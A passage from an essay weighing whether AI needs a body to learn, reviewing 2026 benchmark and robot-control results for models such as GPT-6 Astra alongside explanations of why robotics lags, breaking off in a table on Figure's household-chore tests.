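The strongest evidence against the learning claim is what the largest models can now do. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and afterwards solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

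The research organisation METR measures AI progress on software tasks by how long those tasks take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take such a person at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

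ARC-AGI-3 is in some ways a better test than mathematics or programming, which have enormous written records. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported Astra's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and manages its record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record.

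The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models, and the higher one shows how much performance depends on keeping track of earlier moves. Both are far above 0.5%. ARC-AGI-3 also tests the ability to act and learn from the result, which Rafiee and Sutton said a passive observer would lack. Astra can do this in games, without having a body. Its developers may have trained it in other interactive environments, but that training would count as physical experience only if moving a shape on a screen also counts.

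It is harder to say how well such models understand real space. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) reports that the model could steer a small wheeled robot to a toy penguin in most trials, though often by an inefficient route. In one run, the penguin went out of view after the robot drove forward, and GPT-5.1 correctly inferred from pictures that the penguin was now to the left. This inference is much simpler than Astra's mathematics.

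Bakshi argues that high benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because the benchmarks don't test all of those requirements. He is right that no set of scores proves generality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for example, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. So models without bodies are not yet the clear case of general intelligence that would refute the learning claim outright. But they have become competent at advanced mathematics and much of programming, so a defender of the learning claim who accepts Bakshi's standard for a requirement has to name the cognitive tasks that do need a body.

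### Experience at second hand

The obvious objection is that these models did not learn without bodies, because people with eyes and hands wrote the text, took the photographs and rated the answers. The models were therefore trained on the results of billions of hours of physical experience. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how far researchers can separate language from sensory experience if language already contains so much of it. The colour experiments suggest that language does contain a good deal of sensory experience. Harnad, in *Language writ large*, likewise suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding comes from constraints inherent in human language at a large scale.

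The objection is correct that the data came from people with bodies. It would refute the claim that intelligence could have developed in a world where nothing ever had a body. But the learning claim says that each general intelligence needs its own physical interaction, which is false if a machine can learn what it needs from other people's experience. People also learn most of what they know from others, since few have measured the Earth or the movement of a continent themselves.

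Timelines depend partly on whether models can inherit enough knowledge of the physical world from text. That text already exists, so using it causes no delay. Where models match people on a task, the objection that their knowledge is inherited gives no reason to expect them to need robots for that task. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* makes a similar point about models of the mind: if the representations of a grounded and an ungrounded model don't measurably differ, there is little basis for saying grounding matters to the question.

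The objection is stronger for knowledge that people have rarely recorded. People have written at length about geometry but very little about how hard to grip a wet glass, and a photograph of a hand holding the glass doesn't show the pressure. The models Xu and colleagues tested were generally weakest on movement, as would be expected if they had learned only what people thought to record. A model probably doesn't need most of this knowledge to write software, but it may need it to pick up the glass.

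## Tests of general-purpose models put in control of robots

The most direct way to test whether a model has enough knowledge to pick up a glass is to connect it to a robot. In early systems, the model only planned the robot's actions. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a Google system from 2022 in which a language model split a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag". The model could use general knowledge in its plans, such as the fact that a placemat makes a poor rag, but separately trained skills controlled all the robot's movements.

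In November 2025, Spinelli and Martins had GPT-5.1 choose the movements of their small wheeled robot. Each trial repeated the same cycle:

1. The robot's camera took a picture, and software sent it to the model along with a mission, such as finding a toy penguin and touching it.
2. The model wrote a short explanation of what it saw and chose one command: drive forwards or backwards for some number of seconds, or turn by some number of degrees.
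3. The robot's own electronics ran the wheels.
4. The camera took a new picture, and the model received it together with all the earlier pictures and explanations.
5. The cycle continued until the model declared the mission accomplished.

The robot touched the toy penguin in four of five trials. In the other, it got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensors to detect. When the mission was to knock the penguin over, GPT-5.1 succeeded in two of five trials. In one of them, it drove into the penguin, reversed to check whether it had fallen, found it still standing and hit it again.

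Manipulation (grasping, moving or otherwise handling objects) is harder than driving. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which leading models completed between 0 and 5.5% of a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It also lists Anthropic's *Project Fetch: Phase Two* among several recent evaluations in which models could direct robots, but only unreliably.

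### GPT-6 Astra with two simulated arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and promoted it mainly as a model for operating computers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could replace a robot policy, the program or network that computes a robot's next movement from its sensor data. Engineers usually train policies on recordings of robots doing the tasks. Many newer policies are vision-language-action models, networks that convert camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

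The test used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. On each of up to 100 turns, Astra received images from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, along with the numerical position of each arm. It replied with a target for one or both hands, giving a position in metres, an angle and how far to open the gripper. Ordinary software with no learned parts checked whether the arm could reach the target, worked out how each joint should turn and moved the arm. Astra then received new images and a measurement of how far the hand was from the target.

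The software therefore controlled the robot's joints, but Astra had to judge from flat images where everything was, without depth measurements. It had no ready-made skills such as "pick up", but it did have a written description of each task and of how the benchmark awards points.

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials. DM0.5, the best of 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, had succeeded in 19.3%. Nobody reran those policies with the written descriptions, so the comparison wasn't quite even. Astra held first place only briefly. Success rates also varied greatly between tasks. The table compares Astra's success rates on some tasks with those of the best trained policy for each task.

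| Task | Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

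Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the instruction. In the mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues show it selecting the correct tile, but it never completed the task in 50 trials. On a general block-stacking task that awards partial credit, Astra scored 88 out of 100, while none of the four strongest policies scored above 27. But in the tower task, it knocked over the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next one.

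A trained policy may have learned movements that suit one kind of task without learning to interpret a new request. Astra seems able to interpret new requests but not to make the movements they require. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that its failures might come from poor vision or clumsy controls rather than a poor understanding of physics.

They also tested whether Astra could adjust when they interfered with its camera images or movements, using eight scenes in which it had already picked up the right object. It succeeded in all eight when they turned every image upside down, in four when they reversed the coordinate system, and in three when they shifted each movement at random by an average of 10 centimetres. In one of the reversed trials, Astra moved the wrong way, saw the near edge of the table through the wrist camera, noted that it had confused forwards with backwards, and eventually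 picked up a pair of scissors. The tool's description listed the reversed limits, which may have given it a clue, and one trial per scene is very little evidence. But Astra does seem to have learned from the result of its own action, as it had in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### How much of the weakness was in the software

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that much of Astra's apparent clumsiness came from the harness connecting it to the robot. They started with Zhang and colleagues' harness, made one change at a time and kept the changes that helped. To save money, they used a smaller set of 111 trials covering all 42 tasks. The scores include partial credit.

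| Harness | Score | Minimum cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' original | 29.7 | not given |
| Astra keeps every image from the trial | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Each movement stops after at most 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Clearer readings from the grippers | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Estimated depth for each image | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Astra may calculate positions in code, with no limit on turns | 50.3 | $12.53 |

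The short movements helped because the planning software sometimes swung the arm wildly across the table, and in the original harness Astra saw nothing until the swing was over. With depth images, the gripper closed on empty air 16 times in 42 trials, down from 41 without them. A separate program had estimated the depths from the ordinary camera images, with errors of tens of centimetres, so Astra evidently didn't need precise measurements to benefit. Astra scored 37.4 at high reasoning effort and 38.0 at medium, so more reasoning didn't help.

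With every change in place, Astra succeeded in 43% of trials without any training on the tasks. Its score for precise tasks rose from 12.7 to 29.1, slightly higher than that of any trained policy on the September leaderboard, though the comparison is rough because the evaluation sets differ. The improvement is a good reason not to treat the first results as a measure of Astra's knowledge, some of which the harness had made hard to use. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) likewise reports that Astra worked faster when it had a description of the robot's geometry or reusable programs.

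Showing Astra how to do a task has had inconsistent effects. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one successful example from a different arrangement of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example was in pictures and to 12.9% when it was in writing. Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit either. But the Joint Research Team reports a large benefit in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Before the test, the team let Astra study the recordings that engineers use to train ordinary policies, and write itself notes, sample movements and small programs. This raised its success rate on four tasks with a simulated humanoid from 70.8% to 90.8%. The benefit was smaller for tasks that differed from the recordings.

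The Joint Research Team's most striking result is 81.9% success on RoboDojo, almost four times the rate Zhang and colleagues found. The team allowed up to ten times the usual number of movements, which they say roughly tripled the success rate. That implies about 27% success within the normal limit, so the extra movements probably account for most of the difference between the two results. In simulation, a robot that drops a cup can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing. The 81.9% also shouldn't count as evidence of what a model can learn without a body, because Astra studied recordings of the movements of robots that had already done the tasks.

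### Fingers, contact and balance

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), researchers at a robotics company compared Astra working alone with Astra supervising a trained policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy proposed a series of movements, and Astra could let the first few go ahead or replace them with its own.

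On ten RoboDojo tasks, with five trials each, Astra succeeded in 26% of trials alone and in 48% with the policy's help. The policy's published results on the same tasks average about 16%. The policy supplied 86% of the movements in the joint trials, so Astra improved the results mainly by stepping in at the right moments. With simulated five-fingered hands, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100 and the policy alone scored 44.2. Together they scored 61.6, with Astra making only 12% of the movements. When Astra worked alone, it often closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. It could also be wrong about whether it had finished, and in one trial it declared an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side.

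The policy didn't help Astra on another benchmark, which mostly involves picking things up with one arm and putting them somewhere else. Engineers hadn't trained π0.5 on those tasks, and on its own it succeeded in 36% of trials. Astra succeeded in 98% on its own and 92% with the policy. So Astra can do simple grasping in unfamiliar scenes better than a network trained on robot recordings, but it needs help when success depends on how several fingers or two arms press on an object together.

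In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) designed tasks that were easy to understand but required exact angles and combined turning and sliding movements. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of these, compared with 76% on an established benchmark of two-armed tasks. When given readings from simulated touch sensors, it could use them to correct its movements. Missing contact information may therefore explain some of its failures, though the low score on exact movements suggests that it also has trouble working out how a solid object has to move.

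Astra failed at walking when it had to specify the motion of the whole body. The Galbot team gave it five attempts at one obstacle course, and it became steadier but never reached the end. Thirty seconds of movement required 250 answers at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and a half hours in total. The simulator froze the robot in mid-step while it waited for each answer, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one.

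Later models have improved at some of this. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a test that the company Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the September version. Every model earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. But none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got a total of five dishes into the rack. When they managed to lift a box onto a shelf, they did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms, without using the fingers.

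### Real robots

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on physical robot arms but stopped early because it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They thought Astra understood the tasks better than it carried them out, as they had also concluded from the simulation.

Other teams completed their trials. Zhou and colleagues report that Astra had a 40% success rate on physical robots with no examples or extra training. It picked things up and put them down reliably, but it failed some of the more constrained tasks every time and sometimes chose unsafe grips. The Joint Research Team found a similar pattern across eight robot set-ups, including a humanoid and a wheeled robot with an arm. They saw Astra move a camera to get a better view. They also found that allowing ten times as many movements, which had helped greatly in simulation, was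 impractical on hardware that can break.

The non-profit Robocurve had Astra use physical robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in eight. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in two of 20 attempts.

Robocurve also timed Astra at standing three bottles upright, which would take a person a few seconds. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average cost of $164. Robocurve then let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once instead of waiting for a response after each one. Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra then succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes and an average cost of $12.72. The cost fell thirteenfold without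 any change to the model, so current prices are a poor guide to costs in a few years. Astra's slow responses may be harder to fix. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on the robot itself, so a robot would still need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed.

HomeBody is the most ambitious of these systems. Gio Huh, C. Karen Liu and colleagues, from Stanford and Caltech, put Astra in charge of a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, in a kitchen it had never seen. Astra first decided where the robot should look while cameras and a laser scanner measured the room. The system used these measurements to build a simulated copy of the kitchen, which served as a memory of where out-of-sight things were. The robot then gathered bags of coffee on the island and threw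 away spoiled cartons of milk and juice. In a second task, someone asked for their medicine without saying where it was. Astra searched the stored images, found the right drawer and had the robot open it and hand over the tablets.

In HomeBody, Astra used five stored skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and specified which objects to use them on. A laptop calculated the arm movements, whereas in RoboDojo Astra steered the arms itself. The HomeBody setup is similar to having a visitor follow a chatbot's instructions in a stranger's kitchen. It provides good evidence that Astra can find its way through an unfamiliar room and plan a household chore, but less evidence about whether Astra itself can handle a carton.

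The demonstration was also small. It covered two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot did not go on to make the coffee. Berliner Zeitung reports that the robot stood still while Astra was thinking, that its finger motors overheated with long use, and that the researchers sped up most of the video, by up to 14 times for the drawer.

### Whether Astra had seen robots before

These results count against the learning claim only if the models learned without bodies. Spinelli and Martins say that GPT-5.1 was trained on text and images alone, with no access to real or simulated environments. Wang and colleagues write that models such as Astra control robots without any robot-specific training. But OpenAI has not published its training data, so both statements are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously say only that nobody tuned the model for their evaluation.

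With the same cameras, commands and planning software, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of RoboDojo trials and Astra in 22.5%. Better spatial reasoning might explain the gap, since OpenAI had advertised Astra's ability to build three-dimensional models of houses and car transmissions. Training on robot data might also explain it. OpenAI has its own robotics staff, one of whom showed Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

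How much this would matter for the learning claim depends on the kind of data. Video of robots, or logs of their movements, would be second-hand experience, like text. A defender of the learning claim would still have to explain how a model trained only on such data from other bodies could control a new one and stack blocks. But if Astra had spent part of its training moving simulated arms and seeing the results, it would have had a body of sorts while it was learning, and its success would not be evidence that a model can do without one.

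Under the physical definition of AGI, how far a skill extends matters more than where it came from. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra had "kind of shocked people" in robotics but was "not very useful" at present. On this evidence, both reactions seem right to me if "useful" means doing chores at a tolerable speed.

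## Explanations of why robots have lagged behind other AI

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. That description still partly fits the best models of 2026, which can solve research-level mathematics problems but can hardly load a dishwasher. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each proposed cause implies a different timeline. For instance, developers might collect missing data within a few years, but they can't record touch until someone builds good enough sensors.

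### Evolution's head start

Moravec attributed the lag to evolution. In a passage quoted in *On logic and generative AI* (2024), he says that for about a billion years, competition favoured the animal that could "most quickly produce a correct action from inconclusive perceptions". Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to make people good at it, and they find it hard. Seeing and walking feel easy because people are extremely good at both.

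This suggests that robots will take a long time, but not how long. It also implies that the earlier a skill evolved, the harder it should be for machines, which often isn't true. Animals could see long before any could talk, but computers learned to recognise objects in photographs about a decade before chatbots could hold a good conversation. Animals also walked long before they used tools, but robots now walk well and still handle tools badly.

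Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more careful version of the evolutionary argument:

1. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while it would take about 100 terabytes to store the strengths of the brain's connections. So evolution can't have written most of the brain's knowledge into the genes. It can only have shaped the brain's layout, its basic instincts and its way of learning.
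2. By about the age of 30, a brain has done the equivalent of 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Leading AI systems use at least as much computing and far more data. Where people still do better, their brains must have better algorithms.
3. Evolution will have found its best algorithms for skills that are both very old and important for survival and reproduction, such as perception and movement.

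Erdil therefore expects AI to take over a task sooner if evolution has done little to optimise people for it, and if developers have much more training data than a person encounters in a lifetime. He treats a wide gap between the best people and the median person, after equal training, as a rough sign that evolution has done little to optimise a skill. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. He expected the abstract parts of mathematics and research to be automated early, along with software engineering, novels, music and some of the work of senior managers. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because they need dexterity. He didn't include teachers and pharmacists in this later group, because they work in person but don't depend on skilled hands.

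The forecast assumes that evolution kept finding improvements. If evolution had reached the best possible design early, the extra time would have made no difference. The forecast also assumes that a small spread in ability indicates a highly evolved skill. One reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however hard they trained. Another replied that running, unlike gymnastics, is an ancient skill, and that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only four and a half times the record. By contrast, giving the same person four and a half times as long to think would not help them beat a chess champion.

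Erdil's view predicts that an AI mathematician will arrive before a robot plumber. So far the order has matched that prediction, but anyone who thinks robots merely lack training data would have predicted the same order. A better test of his view is whether a robot can learn a manual skill from as little practice as a person needs. If it can, that would suggest that the brain has no special advantage. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that teaching a robot to turn a sock inside out required about eight hours of data.

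### A paradox nobody has tested

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he says nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. If the paradox holds, the tasks that are hardest for people should be the easiest for AI.

The result depends on which tasks go into the sample. Narayanan gives examples of four kinds:

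| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, because they are trivial, or to tasks that are hard for both, because nobody is making progress on them. The remaining tasks will seem to confirm Moravec's paradox whatever the pattern across all tasks. A fair test would need tasks chosen independently of researchers' interests, such as a random sample from records of what people do in a day. If the paradox still appeared, Narayanan would be wrong. Progress in 2026 can't settle this, because most reported results come from tasks that researchers chose.

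His objection holds against a general law, but it doesn't explain the lag in robotics. A biased choice of tasks could lead researchers to believe that how hard a task is for humans predicts how easy it will be for AI. That bias can't explain why robots fail to load dishwashers, a job plenty of people would pay to have done.

Narayanan also objects that the paradox is a poor guide to future progress. Researchers used to cite computer vision as an example of it, until object recognition improved dramatically in about 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but the improvement also required graphics chips, which researchers had only recently thought of using for AI. A forecaster who trusted the paradox in 2011 would have expected a long wait. Narayanan concludes that robotics could also have a breakthrough at any time, so the paradox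 is no reason to expect a delay.

He is equally sceptical that reasoning is easy for AI. In chess, a program gets immediate feedback on millions of moves, but nothing can reliably mark millions of legal arguments. The results of 2026 don't clearly contradict him. Models have made the most progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not produce acceptable open-ended research.

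### The 100,000-year data gap

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, attributes Moravec's paradox to a lack of training data, since people rarely write down how they move. This fits the history of computer vision better than the evolutionary explanation does. Vision is an ancient evolved skill, as movement is, but computer vision advanced sooner than robotics, and the web is full of captioned photographs to train on.

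It also explains why walking came before manipulation. Engineers can have a simulated robot try to walk millions of times and then install the resulting program on a real one. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* reports that nearly every humanoid company does this. After the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice, a model from the company Skild could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half. Simulation works less well for manipulation, which depends on friction and on small changes in the shape of the objects the robot touches. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand learned to hammer a nail with a grip that probably wouldn't have worked in reality, partly because the simulator got friction wrong.

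The roboticist Ken Goldberg has tried to measure the shortage. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, compares two amounts of data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from teleoperation, in which a human controls a robot remotely, came to about one year:

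100,000 years of text and images ÷ 1 year of robot data = 100,000

He doesn't give the reading speed he used for the larger figure, but the figure is plausible, since LeCun's estimate for text alone comes to about 57,000 years of nonstop reading. The figure for robots is consistent with the roughly 10,000 hours of data used to train Physical Intelligence's first model, which is a little over a year.

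At that rate, Goldberg says, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. He doesn't expect it to take that long, but uses the figure to argue that teleoperation alone is far too slow. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but working out precise finger movements from flat images is extremely difficult. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for one job and let them collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But all of that data comes from one narrow kind of work, and a general robot needs variety. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said he didn't expect humanoid butlers or surgeons within "even 10 years".

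Since then, the amount of data has grown. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists one model trained on 20,000 hours of robot data and another trained on 20,000 hours of first-person video. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI says it collected more than 100,000 hours in under a year. That is about 11 years of data and would reduce Goldberg's ratio to around 9,000. In May 2026, a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film the work with cameras on the cleaners' caps.

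The roboticist Chris Paxton argues in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that a company could close the gap in a few years. He aims for 2 trillion tokens, the size of the dataset for the language model Llama 2, and assumes that a robot produces 10 useful tokens a second:

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (10 × 31,557,600 seconds a year) ≈ 6,300 years

No robot does something informative every second, so he raises this to 70,000 years. He then supposes a fleet of 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data:

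70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

Paxton estimates the cost of the fleet at about a billion dollars. The last two divisions are the weakest part of the calculation. If each year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, the total is 21 years of data rather than 100, and the answer becomes 3.3 years. If neither substitute helped with manipulation, the answer would be 70 years. Paxton acknowledges that the hard part of robotics may be the contact between gripper and object, which would require more data from real robots.

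Goldberg's comparison also assumes that robots need about as much data of their own as chatbots needed text, though he suspects they need more. But engineers now usually start with a model that has already learned from the web. A general-purpose robot trained on a few decades of data would refute his estimate. No such robot exists, but some results suggest that robots may need less data than he assumes. Physical Intelligence taught its robot most of a set of household tasks with less than nine hours of new data each. It still needed the large robot dataset used to train its existing model, because a model that had learned only from the web failed every task after the same extra training. If OpenAI didn't train Astra on robot data, its results in simulation also suggest that web data can replace some robot data.

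### Touch

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, in September 2025, that the data then used to train humanoids leaves out touch. If touch is essential, even a thousand times as much of the same data won't help. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training humanoids on video of people using their hands. Teleoperation records little more than video does, because operators can't feel what the robot touches and can do little with its fingers except open and close them.

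A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

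Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture and process them. Speech recognition systems learned from enormous datasets, but engineers first used methods developed for telephones to convert the sound into a form that kept what listeners need. Image recognition benefited from cameras and from a network design inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Engineers have no comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. If Brooks is right, they will have to develop that technology and then collect new data before robots can catch up. He expected this to take more than a decade, though a group at MIT has begun recording touch with a sensor-covered robot hand that copies the movements of a person's fingers.

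The match experiment doesn't show that dexterity requires touch, since the woman did light the match. She had also learned to light matches when she had feeling in her fingertips, and a robot trained from the start without touch might learn to rely on other signals. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she lives remarkably independently but doesn't have the dexterity that factory work or nursing requires.

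Within months, a robot did delicate work using only cameras, which counts against Brooks's argument. Brooks had cited a list of 15 household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, including cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence's robot cleaned its hand, used a key and spread peanut butter on bread, all without force sensors. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that 11 tasks were completed, which seems to include peeling an orange with a tool the rules didn't allow. Holson had thought the key and the peanut butter would require a sense of force. He now thinks a camera near the fingers can substitute for that sense by showing how the rubber fingertips bend and the bread squashes. He has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

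The robot succeeded only 52% of the time on average, so robots might still need touch to get from demonstrations to reliable work. Cameras also can't help when the hand is out of sight. Brooks gives the example of feeling for something in the inside pocket of a bag, and Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot would find keys in a pocket. The 2026 evidence weakens Brooks's claim that camera-based training won't produce dexterity, but it leaves his argument mostly intact for work that people do by feel.

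### Robot bodies and remote operators

Robot bodies may also be inadequate, whatever controls them. Some forecasters argue that if software were the only obstacle, companies could already use human intelligence instead by having people run the robots remotely. Many people around the world would do this for a few dollars an hour. Yet teleoperated robots are rare in ordinary jobs, which suggests that a human-level AI couldn't do those jobs with today's robots either.

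Brooks's account of robot hands supports this. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for industry, where most robots still use suction cups or two parallel jaws. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* takes the opposite view, that robots mainly lack the physical intuition people get from experience.

But teleoperation may be rare for other reasons. One is delay. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and longer on real networks, so a remote operator would find it hard to catch a slipping glass. Software running on the robot would avoid this delay. Remote operators also can't feel what the robot is holding, but that is partly a hardware problem, and an AI using the same robot would share it.

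Cost may matter most. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton puts the price of a mobile teleoperation kit with four arms at a bit over $30,000. If the kit lasts three years at 2,000 hours a year, it costs $5 an hour before repairs. If the operator earns $3 an hour and takes four times as long as someone working in person, then work that person could do in an hour costs $32. Software that was equally slow but ran the robot for 8,000 hours a year would reduce this to $5 plus computing costs. So a robot that is too expensive to run with a human operator might still be worth running with AI.

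The test works better when applied to one task at a time. Engineers usually teach a robot by teleoperating it through the task hundreds of times, which is possible only if its body can do the task. If a person can teleoperate the robot to use a key but its own program can't make it do so, the problem is software. In Physical Intelligence's attempt at Holson's challenges, hardware ruled out only two tasks under the rules: peeling the orange without a tool, and hanging up an inside-out shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The company plans to fix the gripper in its next version. These results count against the idea that present hardware rules out most housework. But a demonstration lasts only minutes, so it doesn't test durability, and one of Brooks's complaints about jointed fingers is that they wear out too soon for a factory.

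## Experiments in teaching robots general skills

If a person can steer a robot through a chore by teleoperation, engineers can record the movements and train a network to reproduce them. The robot may then fold towels well on the table where it learned, but getting it to fold other towels on other tables is much harder. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), this kind of generalization is the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

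### How engineers train a vision-language-action model

Engineers usually train a vision-language-action model in three or four stages:

1. They start with a network that has learned from web images and text to describe pictures, answer questions about them and locate objects. It can recognise a towel but has no idea how to move an arm.
2. They train it on recordings of robots, mostly from teleoperation. For each moment in a recording, the network receives the camera images, the robot's position and an instruction, and it proposes the next movements. Training then brings these closer to the movements the operator made.
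3. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on hundreds or thousands of demonstrations of one task.
4. Sometimes they add reinforcement learning, so that the robot also learns from its own attempts at the task.

In the second and third stages, the robot learns by imitation. A well-known weakness of this method is that a small mistake can put the robot in a position missing from the operators' recordings, so it has no example to follow and makes a larger mistake. Varied recordings help because they cover more of these positions.

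The finished network also has to be fast. Figure, a humanoid robot company, divides its model into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that produces movements. According to Figure's *Helix*, the whole network runs on low-power chips inside the robot, so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait for a data centre, as it did with Astra.

### Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure published a test of whether videos of people help a robot work in homes it has never seen. The videos came from Index, a collection Figure builds through a phone app by paying people to film themselves working. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads of the app in 108 countries and 30 minutes of new video every second. Each 1,000 hours of video includes 373 different tasks and 1,146 different objects.

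Figure first trained its Helix 2.5 model on Index alone, skipping the usual stage of training on web data. It then fine-tuned three versions, one for each chore. For comparison, it trained networks of the same design on the same chore data without Index. None of the training data came from the 30 test homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the chore data didn't include the toys, towels or bedding used in the test. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that Figure set the scoring rules beforehand.

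The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed with two pillows and a duvet. An unfinished chore counted as a failure, and so did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
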